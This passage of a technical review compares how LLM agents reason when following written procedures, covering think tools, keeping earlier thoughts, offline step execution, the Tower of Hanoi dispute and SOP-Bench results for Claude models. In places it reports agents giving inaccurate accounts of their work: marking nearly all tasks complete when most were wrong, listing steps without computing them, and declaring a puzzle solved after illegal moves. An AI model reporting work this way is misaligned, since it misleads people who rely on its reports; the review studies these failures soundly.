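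Li and colleagues found clearer losses when they required function-calling agents to call a "think" function before every action. All six models they tested this way did worse on the retail tasks, and five did worse on the airline tasks, where GPT-5 fell from 50% to 42% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 58% to 20%.

They attribute this to agents telling customers less when required to think first. In one task, a customer wants to return several things and cancel a garden hose, but would rather keep the hose than cancel the rest of the order with it. The agent without required thoughts warned that it could only cancel the whole order, so the customer kept the order. The agent with required thoughts asked the customer to confirm the cancellation without mentioning this limit. The customer confirmed, and the task failed.

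Human annotation of 20 DeepSeek-V3.1 runs supports the general pattern. The agent made about 47 informative statements per run without required thoughts and 38 with them. Li and colleagues found that an instruction to disclose as much as possible raised average success by 1.3 to 2.9 points in three models. However, they gave the instruction to agents that had no required thoughts, so the result doesn't show that disclosure would reverse the harm from requiring thoughts.

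The experiment also doesn't cleanly compare thinking with no thinking, because GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and gpt-oss-120b are reasoning models that probably did hidden reasoning in both conditions. For them, it tested the effect of requiring extra thoughts. And an agent that carries out a procedure without talking to anyone can't lose points for communicating too little.

### Thinking before a response and thinking between tool calls

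Anthropic reported much better results on tau-bench when Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an optional "think" tool, which let it write between tool calls. It compared the tool with extended thinking, in which the model reasoned before it began its response, and with a baseline that had neither.

The measure is pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds on a task in all of $k$ independent attempts, averaged over the tasks. A company that handles the same type of case every day needs a high score at large $k$. These are the developer's own scores on the airline tasks:

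| Setup | One attempt ($k=1$) | All of five attempts ($k=5$) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.332 | 0.100 |
| Extended thinking | 0.412 | 0.160 |
| Think tool | 0.404 | 0.100 |
| Think tool and tailored prompt | 0.584 | 0.340 |

The think tool and extended thinking performed about equally on a single attempt, so being able to think between tool calls gave no visible advantage over thinking before the response. But the comparison doesn't fully separate thinking once from thinking throughout, because a new response begins after each customer message, so extended thinking could also take into account some of what had happened so far.

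Most of the improvement came with the tailored prompt. The tool alone did no better than the baseline when success meant completing a task in all five attempts. The prompt included instructions to use the tool after receiving results and before acting, and to begin by listing the rules that applied to the request, along with examples of such reasoning. Anthropic didn't test these instructions without the tool, or with extended thinking, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from having a place to think and how much from the advice on what to think about.

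On the retail tasks, where the policy is simpler, the tool alone raised the single-attempt score from 0.783 to 0.812. On SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs to fix, Anthropic reported an average gain of 1.6%. The company found no gain for single or parallel tool calls, or for simple instructions with few constraints.

These results are compatible with the losses that Li and colleagues found. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could choose when to use the tool, and its baseline had no hidden reasoning. GPT-5 had to call the function before every action and could already reason without it.

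A think tool also helped in an experiment with ARC-AGI-1, a collection of puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few coloured grids. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) reports that a single chain-of-thought call solved 30.00% of the puzzles within two attempts. An agent pipeline that could run code to check its answers solved 57.50%. Removing its think tool lowered this to 51.75% and cut the cost by 32%. Feedback and the division of work therefore accounted for most of the improvement over offline reasoning. The experiment doesn't show whether the remaining 5.75 points came from having a separate place to think or from writing more.

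### Does the agent need its earlier thoughts?

If thoughts between actions help, they could do so in two ways. Writing a thought lets the model work something out before its next action, and leaving the thought in the context lets the model refer to it in later steps. Developers have mostly tested the effect of leaving thoughts in the context.

MiniMax (2025) tested M2, its large open model for agent work (*The MiniMax-M2 Series*, 2026), with and without the thoughts from earlier turns. Keeping the thoughts raised M2's score from 64 to 87 on Tau², the successor to tau-bench, and from 31.4 to 44.0 on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches. The gains were 7.8 points on GAIA, 6.0 on xBench and only 2.2 on SWE-bench Verified (from 67.2 to 69.4).

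The model could think between tool calls in both conditions, so the figures support keeping its earlier thoughts in context, although MiniMax presents the result as evidence for interleaved thinking. M2 presumably learned to work with those thoughts in context, so removing them may have hurt its performance in a way that wouldn't affect a model trained without them. *DeepTool* (2026) reports a similar advantage for keeping earlier thoughts, on all seven of its benchmarks, also with a model trained to alternate thinking and tool use.

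Other experiments found less benefit. In *Think or Remember* (2026), Qwen3.7-Plus continued 159 pairs of runs in ScienceWorld, a text game about science experiments. One run in each pair kept the model's earlier reasoning and the other did not. The model succeeded 91 times with the reasoning and 87 times without, which is no real difference, and made about 19% more calls with it. In one run that kept the reasoning, the model repeated the same 371-token block, whereas without the old reasoning it wrote something different each time.

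Earlier reasoning seems to matter most when it contains information the agent hasn't recorded elsewhere. *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026) describes an office task on which an agent scored 0.87 with all its reasoning kept and 0.67 with all of it deleted. Keeping only the latest piece of reasoning restored the full score. In another test, where the agent had already saved its code to disk, deleting the reasoning didn't change the score, but the agent wrote more than twice as much new reasoning. For a written procedure, a record of completed steps and their results might make much of the earlier reasoning unnecessary.

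### What happens when a result changes the situation

*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) tests both possible benefits on a task where early conclusions go out of date. The agent has to move unlocked log files to an archive and must never touch a locked file. It starts with a list of which files are locked. After its second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job switches a random file between locked and unlocked, and names the file but not its new state. The agent can always work out the new state from the record by counting the switches.

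Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file. When it reasoned before each command, it broke the rule in 1.4% to 2.3% of attempts. For Qwen3.5-9B, the rates were 15.2% without reasoning and 3.4% to 4.8% with it. The low rates include runs in which the software deleted each thought before the next turn, so most of the benefit came from writing the thought rather than from keeping it available in later turns.

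For Qwen3-8B, keeping the earlier reasoning lowered the violation rate by only another 0.5 points in these eight-turn runs. It helped more in sixteen-turn runs, where the rate fell from 4.6% to 1.7%. It also helped agents that had stopped reasoning. At saved points in earlier runs, Qwen3.5-9B without fresh reasoning made 9.75 violations per 100 decisions when it had none of the earlier reasoning, and 1.25 when it had all of it.

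But an old note can mislead the agent once the facts change. Mouseli and Moayedi picked 75 points where the agent had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, then announced a switch that locked it. Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 31 cases when the note was in its context and in 10 when it wasn't. With the note in context, fresh reasoning reduced the errors from 31 to 21. In all 21, the model reasoned to the wrong conclusion, and the same file had been switched at least once before. In a rerun, numbering the announcements so that the model could tell a new switch from an old one reduced the errors from 26 to 13.

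This may explain why moving the thoughts to the start did no harm on ALFWorld, since a plan for searching a house doesn't go out of date the way a conclusion about a lock does. Business procedures contain both kinds of step. "Look up the financial score, then the delivery score" applies whatever the scores are, but whether to approve the supplier depends on those scores. Reasoning probably helps most right after a result that could change the next step.

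Mouseli and Moayedi didn't test an agent that reasoned only once, at the start, so this is an inference from two different experiments. Their models are also small, and the reasoning agents spent more computation on each command than the others.

### Do the actions follow the thoughts?

A thought can only help if it affects what the agent does next, and it may not always do so. In the 2022 WebShop run, the agent approved a pack of 6 and then clicked on the pack of 16. Bhambri and colleagues found that on ALFWorld the action after a thought was invalid 40% of the time for GPT-3.5-Instruct and about 80% of the time for GPT-3.5-Turbo. They take this as evidence that the models can't put their thoughts into practice.

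However, an invalid action can still match the thought before it. An agent that writes "next I need to take the bottle" and then tries to take it from across the room has done what it wrote. The study also gives a figure of 90% for Claude 3 Haiku, but that model couldn't produce a correctly worded command in any game, with or without thoughts.

A better test is to replace the reasoning and see whether the action changes. Mouseli and Moayedi gave their agents reasoning written for a slightly different history, in which one file had the opposite lock value. The agents acted on that reasoning even though their own record contradicted it. A row of dots as long as the real reasoning didn't reproduce its benefit, and neither did an accurate table of which files were locked. The models apparently needed to work out what the facts meant for the next command, and then did what they had written.

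If the same holds for larger models, thoughts influence what an agent does, and bad thoughts can make it perform worse. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes agents that did worse because they thought first. One tried to solve a calculation in its reasoning and never called the code tool, which the version without thinking used correctly. Another decided an online document was inaccessible before trying to open it. The equivalent error in following a written procedure would be to skip a prescribed lookup because the agent had convinced itself of the answer.

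### How many thoughts does a run need?

An agent can think before some actions and not others. In *When Should Agents Think?*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) took successful runs by Qwen3.5-9B, deleted all the reasoning after a certain turn, and checked whether the model would still choose the same actions. Some thoughts supported only the next action, while others were enough for several more.

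They then trained the model to skip thoughts it didn't need. Compared with ordinary training on the same tasks, this cut reasoning by 32.3% on ScienceWorld and 80.2% on WebShop, with about the same success. On AppWorld, where the agent operates everyday apps, it cut reasoning by 46.4%. The method leaves the reasoning in the first turn alone, so the trained agents tend to plan at the start and reason again where needed.

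Without special training, giving the same model a think tool so it could choose whether to think didn't help. It scored 14.0% on WebShop and 43.6% on AppWorld, slightly below its 15.6% and 46.2% with ordinary ReAct. The trained model reached 53.4% and 65.1%, but most of that improvement presumably came from practice on the tasks rather than from thinking less.

Extra thoughts can also reduce physical precision. *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus planned better in simulated environments when they thought before each action, but did worse at alignment and navigation. An SOP carried out with software tools has few steps that need this precision. There, extra thoughts are more likely to add time and expense, and occasionally to lead the agent to invent a reason to depart from the text.

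None of these experiments keeps the model and the amount of reasoning fixed while varying only whether the reasoning comes before the first action or between actions. Adding thoughts usually adds computation too, and often new instructions or a different action format. The test is even harder to run on the newest Claude and GPT models because developers can no longer turn off their reasoning. The best current guess is that an agent following a written procedure should plan briefly at the start and reason again when a result triggers a condition, but doesn't need to reason before every routine call.

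## How far does reasoning without feedback carry a procedure?

An agent that plans at the start and never reasons again relies entirely on offline reasoning. If the procedure needs nothing from outside, as with a long calculation, the model can carry out every step in text and give the result. If the procedure involves lookups or changes to a database, the model can write a plan for other software to run.

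### Carrying out the steps in text

*When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026) tests models on very simple written procedures. The model receives two numbers and a numbered list of steps, each of which adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides two earlier values. In one example, the numbers are 8 and 7. Step 1 adds them to get 15, step 2 subtracts 7 to get 8, and three more steps lead to a final value of 8. The prompt contains the whole procedure, with no branches or tools.

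The study tested 15 open models on 55,000 of these procedures, which ranged from 5 to 95 steps. On average, the models' first answers were right for 63% of the 5-step procedures and 20% of the 95-step ones. Even the largest model, Kimi-K2.5, with 1.1 trillion parameters, was among those whose accuracy fell by more than 55 points between the shortest and longest procedures. The study didn't include the leading commercial models.

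Some of these procedures involve arithmetic that is hard regardless of how well a model follows steps. A long chain of multiplications can reach $10^{190}$, and the models did about 35 points better on addition and subtraction than on multiplication and division. But even when every value stayed below 100, accuracy fell from 59.6% on the shortest procedures (5 to 15 steps) to 33.6% on the longest (85 to 95).

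The stronger models did much better when the arithmetic was easy. When the inputs were between 0 and 1 and each step used only the latest value and the second input, DeepSeek-V3.2 got every step right in 99.3% of its outputs, on procedures of up to 95 steps. Its accuracy across the whole test was 56.6%.

To locate errors, Panda and colleagues checked each value against the model's own earlier values, so one early mistake didn't make all the later steps count as wrong. Ten of the models showed their working often enough for this check. Their correct prefix, the share of steps before the first error, fell from 88.8% in 5-step procedures to 28.4% in 95-step ones. The models still completed about 27 steps of a 95-step procedure, on average, before making an error.

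A model with the same 96% chance of getting each step right would produce nearly the same figures, about 89% and 25%. So the fall in the correct prefix doesn't show that the models became less reliable as they went on. Arithmetic slips were the most common first error at every length, but the share of first errors that involved using the wrong value, swapping two values or skipping a step rose from 22.5% to 36.3% as length increased. Models also made their first error sooner when steps could refer further back. The correct prefix fell from 46.3% when a step could use only the latest result to 37.6% when it could use any of the last seven.

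### Missing steps and steps that only look right

Many outputs contained fewer steps than the procedure. Panda and colleagues call this under-execution. They counted markers such as "Step 12" in each output and labelled the output exact if the count matched the number of steps in the procedure. The table shows how much the share of exact outputs fell from 5-step to 95-step procedures for some models.

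| Model | Correct first answers, all procedures (%) | Fall in exact outputs (points) | Outputs that show intermediate values (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 60.0 | 2.7 | 15.5 |
| OpenThinker2-7B | 49.0 | 23.4 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 42.9 | 17.7 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 38.6 | 54.0 | 100.0 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 33.8 | 1.1 | 99.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 19.7 | 57.0 | 97.5 |
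| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 2.0 | 7.0 | 1.5 |

The small falls are misleading. gpt-oss-120b and Olmo rarely showed any working, so they had few steps to lose as the procedures got longer. gpt-oss-120b often answered almost immediately, yet it had the best overall accuracy of the 15 models. Nemotron's share of exact outputs barely changed because it tended to write too many step markers for short procedures and too few for long ones.

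The prompt may partly explain the missing steps. It included instructions to show every intermediate step, but also to output only the final answer, so a model that left out its working was following one of two contradictory instructions. This doesn't easily explain why Qwen3-4B-Thinking and the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model left out so many more steps in long procedures, since the contradiction was there at every length.

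Even among outputs with the right number of steps, labelled exact, only 36.9% had every step correct. In 8.8% of exact outputs, the model gave values for fewer than half the steps, in some cases because it had copied out the procedure without doing the calculations. Most of the other incorrect outputs had a value for every step, but at least one was wrong. A value counted as correct only if it was within 0.1% of the right one. With a tolerance of 1%, the correct prefix of one model, Magistral, rises from 51.7% to 85.1%, so many of its errors came from loose rounding.

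The models' steps and answers didn't always agree. Seven of the ten models that showed their steps reached the right answer despite a wrong step in 12% to 20% of cases. Mistral-7B did the opposite when given the example with 8 and 7. It began by answering 12, worked through all the steps correctly to 8, and then answered 12 again. For a company relying on a model's written account of a procedure, a complete list of steps would be weak evidence that the model had carried them out.

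### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The best-known test of this kind uses the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks this takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves, so 7 disks need 127 moves and 10 need 1,023.

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave this puzzle to reasoning models of early 2025, including DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models had to list all the moves without using tools, and a single illegal move made the whole answer wrong. They began to fail at about 7 or 8 disks. Shojaee and colleagues then added the solution to the prompt as a short recursive algorithm, so that the models only had to carry it out. The models still failed at about the same number of disks.

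*BeyondBench* (2025) shows how such an answer can go wrong. Qwen3-4B, a small model, made 22 correct moves on the 7-disk puzzle without a supplied algorithm. On move 23 it put disk 5 on top of the smaller disk 3. It kept making illegal moves until move 63, about halfway through, when it declared that all the disks had reached the target peg.

Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models are limited in their ability to follow logical steps. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the design of the test. At about 10 tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 12 or 13 disks at most, and models may stop well before that. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". The scoring did not distinguish such an answer from a failure to understand the puzzle. It also required a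 perfect answer. If each token has a 99.99% chance of being right, an answer of 10,000 tokens is perfect only 37% of the time.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always got it right, in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. Lawsen pointed out that the larger versions of another of the original puzzles, about getting people across a river, had no solution.

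In a later version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible river crossings and the largest towers but defended the main result. Models usually made their first wrong move long before they ran out of room to answer, at around move 100 of 1,023 with 10 disks. DeepSeek-R1 did slightly worse when randomness in choosing each word was turned off, so that randomness wasn't the main cause. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, then asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, which removed the need for a long answer. It still had difficulty at around 8 disks.

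Output limits therefore don't explain most of the failures. Lawsen's programs do show that the models knew how to solve the puzzle, which is a good reason to have a model write code when a procedure is pure calculation. But a computer would make the moves, so the programs don't show that the models could carry out the steps themselves, which was the point in dispute.

### Can small errors explain the collapse?

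A model's accuracy can collapse at 8 disks even if it can still reason at that size. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 an even simpler rule, which determines the disk for each move directly from the move's number. They asked for the first $c$ moves of a 10-disk puzzle, and accuracy still collapsed as $c$ grew.

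They explain this with a simple model of noise. Each time a language model picks out the relevant part of its context, it is slightly off, and these small errors add up over a long text. The model writes a wrong word once the accumulated error crosses a threshold. If the typical size of the error grows in proportion to $c$, the chance of a perfect answer is

$$a(c) = P\left(z_1^2 + \cdots + z_q^2 < \frac{q}{r c^2}\right)$$

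where each $z$ is a random draw from a standard normal distribution, $r$ is a noise rate, and $q$ is roughly the number of ways to go wrong. For small $c$ the right-hand side is huge and accuracy is close to 100%. As $c$ grows it shrinks quickly, and accuracy drops.

Raju and Netrapalli fitted $r$ and $q$ separately for each model and task, and the curve matched the results well on most of their eight tasks, including the Tower of Hanoi. It failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. When they made the model follow one method of adding, the curve fitted, which suggests that the model had been switching methods for numbers of different lengths.

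A curve with two adjustable numbers can fit many sets of data, so the fit isn't strong evidence for the mechanism. It does show that a sudden-looking collapse is compatible with small errors that build up gradually.

Not all the errors look random, though. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tested models on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of coloured pieces have to swap places. Shojaee and colleagues had also given models an algorithm for this puzzle, but it worked by trying moves and backtracking, so the model still had to search. Pushkin and Abbé instead supplied a rule for choosing a good move from any position, and asked for one step per call.

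Most steps were almost always right, but GPT-5.2, at low reasoning effort with 15 pieces of each colour, got a few wrong more than half the time. The usual cause was miscounting. In a smaller version of the puzzle, GPT-5.2 tended to add an extra blue piece to a long row of blue pieces, and o4-mini tended to leave out a red one. In the Tower of Hanoi, by contrast, o4-mini was wrong at most 8% of the time on any single step with up to 12 disks. This may be why *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) could solve a 20-disk puzzle by asking for one move at a time and taking votes.

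A long procedure is risky even when each step is easy, because small errors accumulate. A short procedure is also risky if it contains a step the model reliably gets wrong, such as counting identical entries in a list.

### What models know about the order of steps

These tests supply every step, but real procedures have gaps, and a model that plans in advance has to fill them from general knowledge. *STEPBENCH* (Rahmani, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested that knowledge on 6,885 everyday procedures from wikiHow, such as making cake flour or blurring the background in Zoom. In one task the model had to put shuffled steps back in order. In others it had to choose a missing step from four options, or find a step that came from a different procedure.

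Reordering was the hardest of the three tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, the best model at this task, restored the original order for 63.0% of the procedures. Its success rate was 86.8% with two steps and 33.1% with nine or more. Gemini 3 Flash did best on the other two tasks, choosing the missing step 78.2% of the time and finding the wrong step 71.1% of the time. Some small models did no better than chance at choosing the missing step.

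The scores for order probably make the models look worse than they are, because many steps can go in either order and the test accepts only one. GPT-5.6 Sol's wrong answers for long procedures were usually close to the original order. When it wrote whole procedures from scratch, an automated judge found no critical failure in 92.1% of them, though the judge agreed with human annotators only 82.5% of the time. The wikiHow procedures also contain mistakes. Annotators checked 200 of them, and a majority judged only 81.5% to be correct.

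Reasoning first helped only in some cases. Qwen3 32B put 48.6% of the procedures in order without thinking and 49.6% with it. Thinking raised its score for choosing missing steps from 30.5% to 43.6%, but the reasoning version of another model, Command A, scored 15 points lower on this task than the ordinary version.

A missing step can ruin a plan that otherwise looks sensible. Llama 3.1 8B's instructions for turning all-purpose flour into cake flour included sifting it several times but left out the cornstarch. An SOP normally gives the order of the steps, but a model still needs procedural knowledge to fill in vague ones such as "verify insurance".

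### Planning every action before running any

For procedures that need outside information, the main attraction of *ReWOO*'s split between planner, workers and solver is that it uses fewer tokens. A ReAct agent calls the model again at every step, and each call includes the whole history so far.

Suppose the procedure and instructions take up $C$ tokens and each of $n$ steps adds $s$ tokens of calls, results and thoughts. The ReAct agent reads

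$$nC + \frac{n(n-1)}{2}s$$

tokens in total. A ReWOO-style system calls the model only twice, for the planner and the solver, and reads at most about $2C + ns$. With 2,000 tokens of instructions and ten steps of 300 tokens each, ReAct reads 33,500 tokens and the plan-first system 7,000. The gap widens as the procedure gets longer, because one of ReAct's terms grows with the square of $n$.

*ReWOO* reports that its system got better results than systems that alternate thoughts, actions and observations, used far fewer tokens, and held up relatively well when tools failed. A fixed plan can't get stuck repeating a failed call, as ReAct agents sometimes do. Continuing with whatever the tools return makes sense when answering a question from several sources, but in the supplier check it could lead to a wrong approval.

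*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) compares several offline prompting methods with agents that receive feedback. On GPT-4o, chain-of-thought used an average of 3,800 tokens per episode, which cost 1.65 US cents, while ReAct used 40,200, which cost 11.06 cents. On the three other models, all cheaper, ReAct used about four to six times as many tokens as chain-of-thought. But Tree of Thoughts, which is also offline and explores several lines of reasoning before settling on one, used 31,000 tokens on GPT-4o.

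Later plan-first systems often let results change the plan, and this makes the savings smaller and less certain. AdaPlan, described in *PilotRL* (2025), works like this:

1. The model writes a plan for the whole task.
2. It takes an action with the plan in its context and reads the result.
3. It continues from there, and can update the plan as it goes.

AdaPlan uses 20% to 30% more tokens per step than ReAct because it carries the plan along, but it needs 30% to 40% fewer steps on complex interactive tasks, which works out to a total token saving of roughly 9% to 28%. In one case, ReAct took more than 12 steps, with many wrong turns, while AdaPlan took 6. *PilotRL* also reports substantial performance gains. However, its token and step figures come from a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, trained specifically to use such plans, so a model without that training may benefit less.

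With a stronger model, the savings nearly disappeared. In *MCP-Cosmos* (2026), agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with many different tools used about 99,000 tokens per task under plain ReAct. With an explicit plan and a second model that predicts what the tools will do, they used between 96,000 and 124,000, depending on the second model, which ranges from 3% less than ReAct to 25% more. Almost all of the tokens were input, consistent with the formula above, and the planning agents still had to read most of that input.

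Planning may also affect how thoroughly an agent works. *PilotRL* and *MCP-Cosmos* both use one agent for the whole task, but *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026), which tests agents on finding the causes of faults in cloud systems, includes a system that splits the work between a planner and a ReAct agent. The planner chooses what to investigate, the ReAct agent investigates it, and the planner uses the evidence to revise its choice until it is ready to name the cause. On a simulated train-booking service, together they scored 0.62 for diagnostic accuracy, close to the 0.63 scored by OpenCode, a coding agent, but only 0.50 for completeness of evidence, against OpenCode's 0.71.

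The planning agent and OpenCode diagnose about equally well, but the planning agent's correct diagnoses are more likely to be ungrounded. This matters when a written procedure requires, for example, five checks before naming a cause. Planning may not be the cause of the difference, since the two agents also differ in other ways.

### When is a plan made in advance enough?

Guides for developers mostly agree on when an agent should plan before acting. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends planning first for well-defined tasks with a known set of tools, and ReAct for tasks where each result determines the next step. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) recommends planning first for financial reporting, which needs steps that an auditor can check. It adds that the software running the plan can range from a simple loop to a full ReAct agent for each step. This practical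 advice is not the result of an experiment, but it fits the evidence.

Most obviously, the planner must know the steps. A good SOP supplies most of them, but where it is vague, the planner has to guess and will not see a result in time to correct the guess.

The results also need to be predictable, at least in form. The planner doesn't have to predict that a supplier's financial score will be 62, only that the lookup will return a number. Even small risks add up over a long plan. If each result has a 98% chance of being the kind the planner predicted, and the results are independent, a 20-step plan has only a 67% chance of finishing without a surprise. That may be acceptable if a surprise stops the run and alerts a person, but it probably isn't if the software carries on regardless.

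Branches are less of a problem when the procedure spells them out. Ten yes-or-no checks allow 1,024 combinations of results, but a planner can cover them with ten conditions if the software that runs the plan can follow conditions. The plan is then a small program that someone can test before using it on real cases.

Verifying a patient's insurance is much harder to plan in advance. The policy may have lapsed, the name may not match, or the insurer's website may require a document the clinic doesn't have. Few SOPs list all of these cases, many of which require judgement about what the result means. A planner can schedule the check, but it has to wait for the result before deciding what to do next.

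## Which scheme does best on business procedures with tools?

Neither function calling nor ReAct is consistently better on business procedures with tools. Which one does better depends on the procedure and the model. In the most detailed comparison, their average scores are close, but one can beat the other by 40 points or more on a single procedure.

That comparison comes from SOP-Bench, Amazon's collection of test tasks. The version that Nandi and colleagues presented at the KDD conference in August 2026 has 2,411 tasks under 13 procedures, including patient registration and aircraft inspection. Two of the procedures are easier and harder versions of the same fraud check.

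### How SOP-Bench tests an agent

Experts wrote the first draft of each procedure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then refined the text and generated the tools and case data, and the experts checked the results. Real procedures are usually messy, so the team added redundant details, ambiguous instructions and unnecessary tools.

In the patient procedure, the agent gets the written instructions and one patient's details. It must check the patient's insurance and prescription cover, work out the health risks, confirm that the pharmacy is in the network, and decide whether the registration succeeds. The instructions include points for smoking, drinking and exercise, such as 2 for a current smoker and −1 for someone who exercises five or more times a week. They also call for a "weighted risk factor index" but give no weights, so the agent presumably has to get the overall risk from one of its six tools.

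The tools are simulated and look up a stored result for each case, so every agent gets the same results and no outside service can fail during a run. A task counts as a success if the agent's final output matches the known answer. Nandi and colleagues don't score the steps in between, so a correct answer counts as a success even if it is ungrounded.

### Two agents that both reason

Nandi and colleagues built a function-calling agent with up to 10 rounds and a ReAct agent with up to 15. The ReAct agent had to call at least one tool before it could answer.

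The function-calling agent does a lot of reasoning, so comparing it with the ReAct agent does not test acting alone against ReAct. Its prompt, which Nandi and colleagues printed in the February 2026 version of the paper, requires it to begin by listing the key points of the procedure and any likely difficulties. It must then log the outcome of every step, write out its calculations for critical steps, and summarise its progress after every three steps. The ReAct prompt requires only a thought before each action. The function-calling agent may therefore write more reasoning than the ReAct agent, and its instructions are close to the combination of early planning and later reasoning that seemed to work best in the experiments on interleaving.

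The two agents may also call tools differently. The main text describes both as using the model's built-in format, but the appendix describes a ReAct agent that writes its actions as text for a script to parse. If the appendix is right, the ReAct agent can fail a task because of a formatting error. A difference between the two scores could come from the format, the prompt or the limit on rounds rather than from when the agent reasons.

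### Results with Claude 4 Opus

Claude 4 Opus, a large model from 2025, had the best average with both agents. The table gives its success rate in percent and the average time per task in seconds.

| Procedure | Tools | Function calling, success | ReAct, success | Function calling, time | ReAct, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient registration | 6 | 92 | 100 | 70 | 102 |
| Sellers' emails | 4 | 98 | 98 | 25 | 31 |
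| Referral fraud, easier version | 3 | 95 | 97 | 54 | 66 |
| Aircraft inspection | 7 | 45 | 97 | 83 | 87 |
| Referral fraud, harder version | 6 | 98 | 96 | 82 | 89 |
| Video moderation | 25 | 79 | 94 | 79 | 63 |
| Dangerous goods | 5 | 73 | 83 | 41 | 28 |
| Warehouse packages | 12 | 56 | 65 | 48 | 76 |
| Fake website traffic | 6 | 79 | 60 | 25 | 130 |
| Customer service | 10 | 56 | 56 | 73 | 145 |
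| Video annotation | 26 | 37 | 38 | 71 | 74 |
| Business verification | 8 | 43 | 31 | 160 | 111 |
| Flagged content | 4 | 36 | 27 | 50 | 138 |
| Average | 9 | 68 | 72 | 66 | 88 |

ReAct averages four points higher than function calling across the 13 procedures, but nearly all of that gap comes from aircraft inspection, where ReAct leads by 52 points. On the other 12 procedures, function calling averages 70.2% and ReAct 70.4%. The difference between the two schemes varies so much across procedures that the four-point gap has a standard error of about five points, so it is not evidence that ReAct would do better on another procedure.

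ReAct took 33% longer than function calling on average. Almost all of the extra time came from fake traffic, flagged content and customer service, and ReAct did no better on any of them. On fake traffic, it took five times as long and scored 19 points lower. On video moderation and dangerous goods, it was faster and more accurate. A company choosing between the two agents would learn more from testing both on its own procedure than from the averages.

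The agents also marked at least 99% of tasks complete on every procedure, including the one for flagged content, where the ReAct agent was right only 27% of the time. For someone relying on the agent, a wrong result marked complete is worse than a reported failure.

### Do other models show the same pattern?

Nandi and colleagues ran eight Claude models with both agents. These are the average success rates over the procedures, in percent:

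| Model | Function calling | ReAct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (second version) | 65.8 | 65.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62.3 | 51.8 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 67.8 | 68.7 |
| Claude 4 Opus | 68.2 | 72.4 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 66.4 | 69.4 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 62.4 | 52.2 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 67.5 | 63.3 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 66.7 | 68.3 |
| Average | 65.9 | 63.9 |

Among the models run with both agents, function calling leads ReAct by two points on average, though each agent does better with four of the models. The paper gives a wider gap, 65.9% to 61.1%, but the 61.1% includes three models from other developers that ran only with ReAct. Three ReAct results are missing for the Claude models, but leaving out the matching function-calling results hardly changes the averages.

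Scores vary much more between models with ReAct (52% to 72%) than with function calling (62% to 68%). All three Opus models, the largest in the Claude family at the time, scored higher with ReAct than with function calling, while Haiku, the smallest, scored ten points lower.

Some of the low ReAct scores probably have little to do with reasoning. On the harder version of the referral-fraud procedure, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded 97% of the time with function calling and 10% with ReAct. On fake traffic, its success rate fell from 63.5% to 2.5%. But with the same ReAct agent, it scored 99% on aircraft inspection, the best of any model. Since the model can carry out the fraud check with function calling, it seems more likely that the script couldn't read its ReAct output than that it reasoned so much worse in that format. The published results for this model don't include completion rates, which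 might settle the question.

On the two procedures where ReAct and function calling differ most, the difference holds for almost every model. On aircraft inspection, ReAct averages 81% over the eight models and function calling averages 44%. ReAct does better with every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On fake traffic, ReAct averages 27% and function calling averages 70%, and function calling does better with all eight models.

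Nandi and colleagues suggest that ReAct is good at inspections with many steps and function calling at deterministic procedures that rely on tools. That fits these two procedures but not some of the others. Warehouse inspection also has many steps, but function calling averages 56% on it and ReAct 44%. The dangerous-goods procedure is highly deterministic, since the agent adds up four severity scores and reads off a class from A to D, yet ReAct does slightly better on it.

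It isn't clear why function calling does so badly on aircraft inspection. The prompt may contribute, because it tells the agent to halt if it can't complete a critical step. Inspections look for mismatches, and an agent might treat one as a reason to stop before the remaining checks. This is only a guess, and testing it would require examining the runs. Running out of rounds is an unlikely reason, because Claude 4 Opus marked every one of these tasks complete.

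### Older and newer results

The first version of the SOP-Bench paper, from June 2025, gave average success rates of 48% for ReAct and 27% for function calling. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were already available then, now both score above 60% with function calling, so newer models can't explain the whole change. Unless the first tests used much weaker models, something in the procedures, tools or prompts must have changed as well. Nandi and colleagues don't explain the difference.

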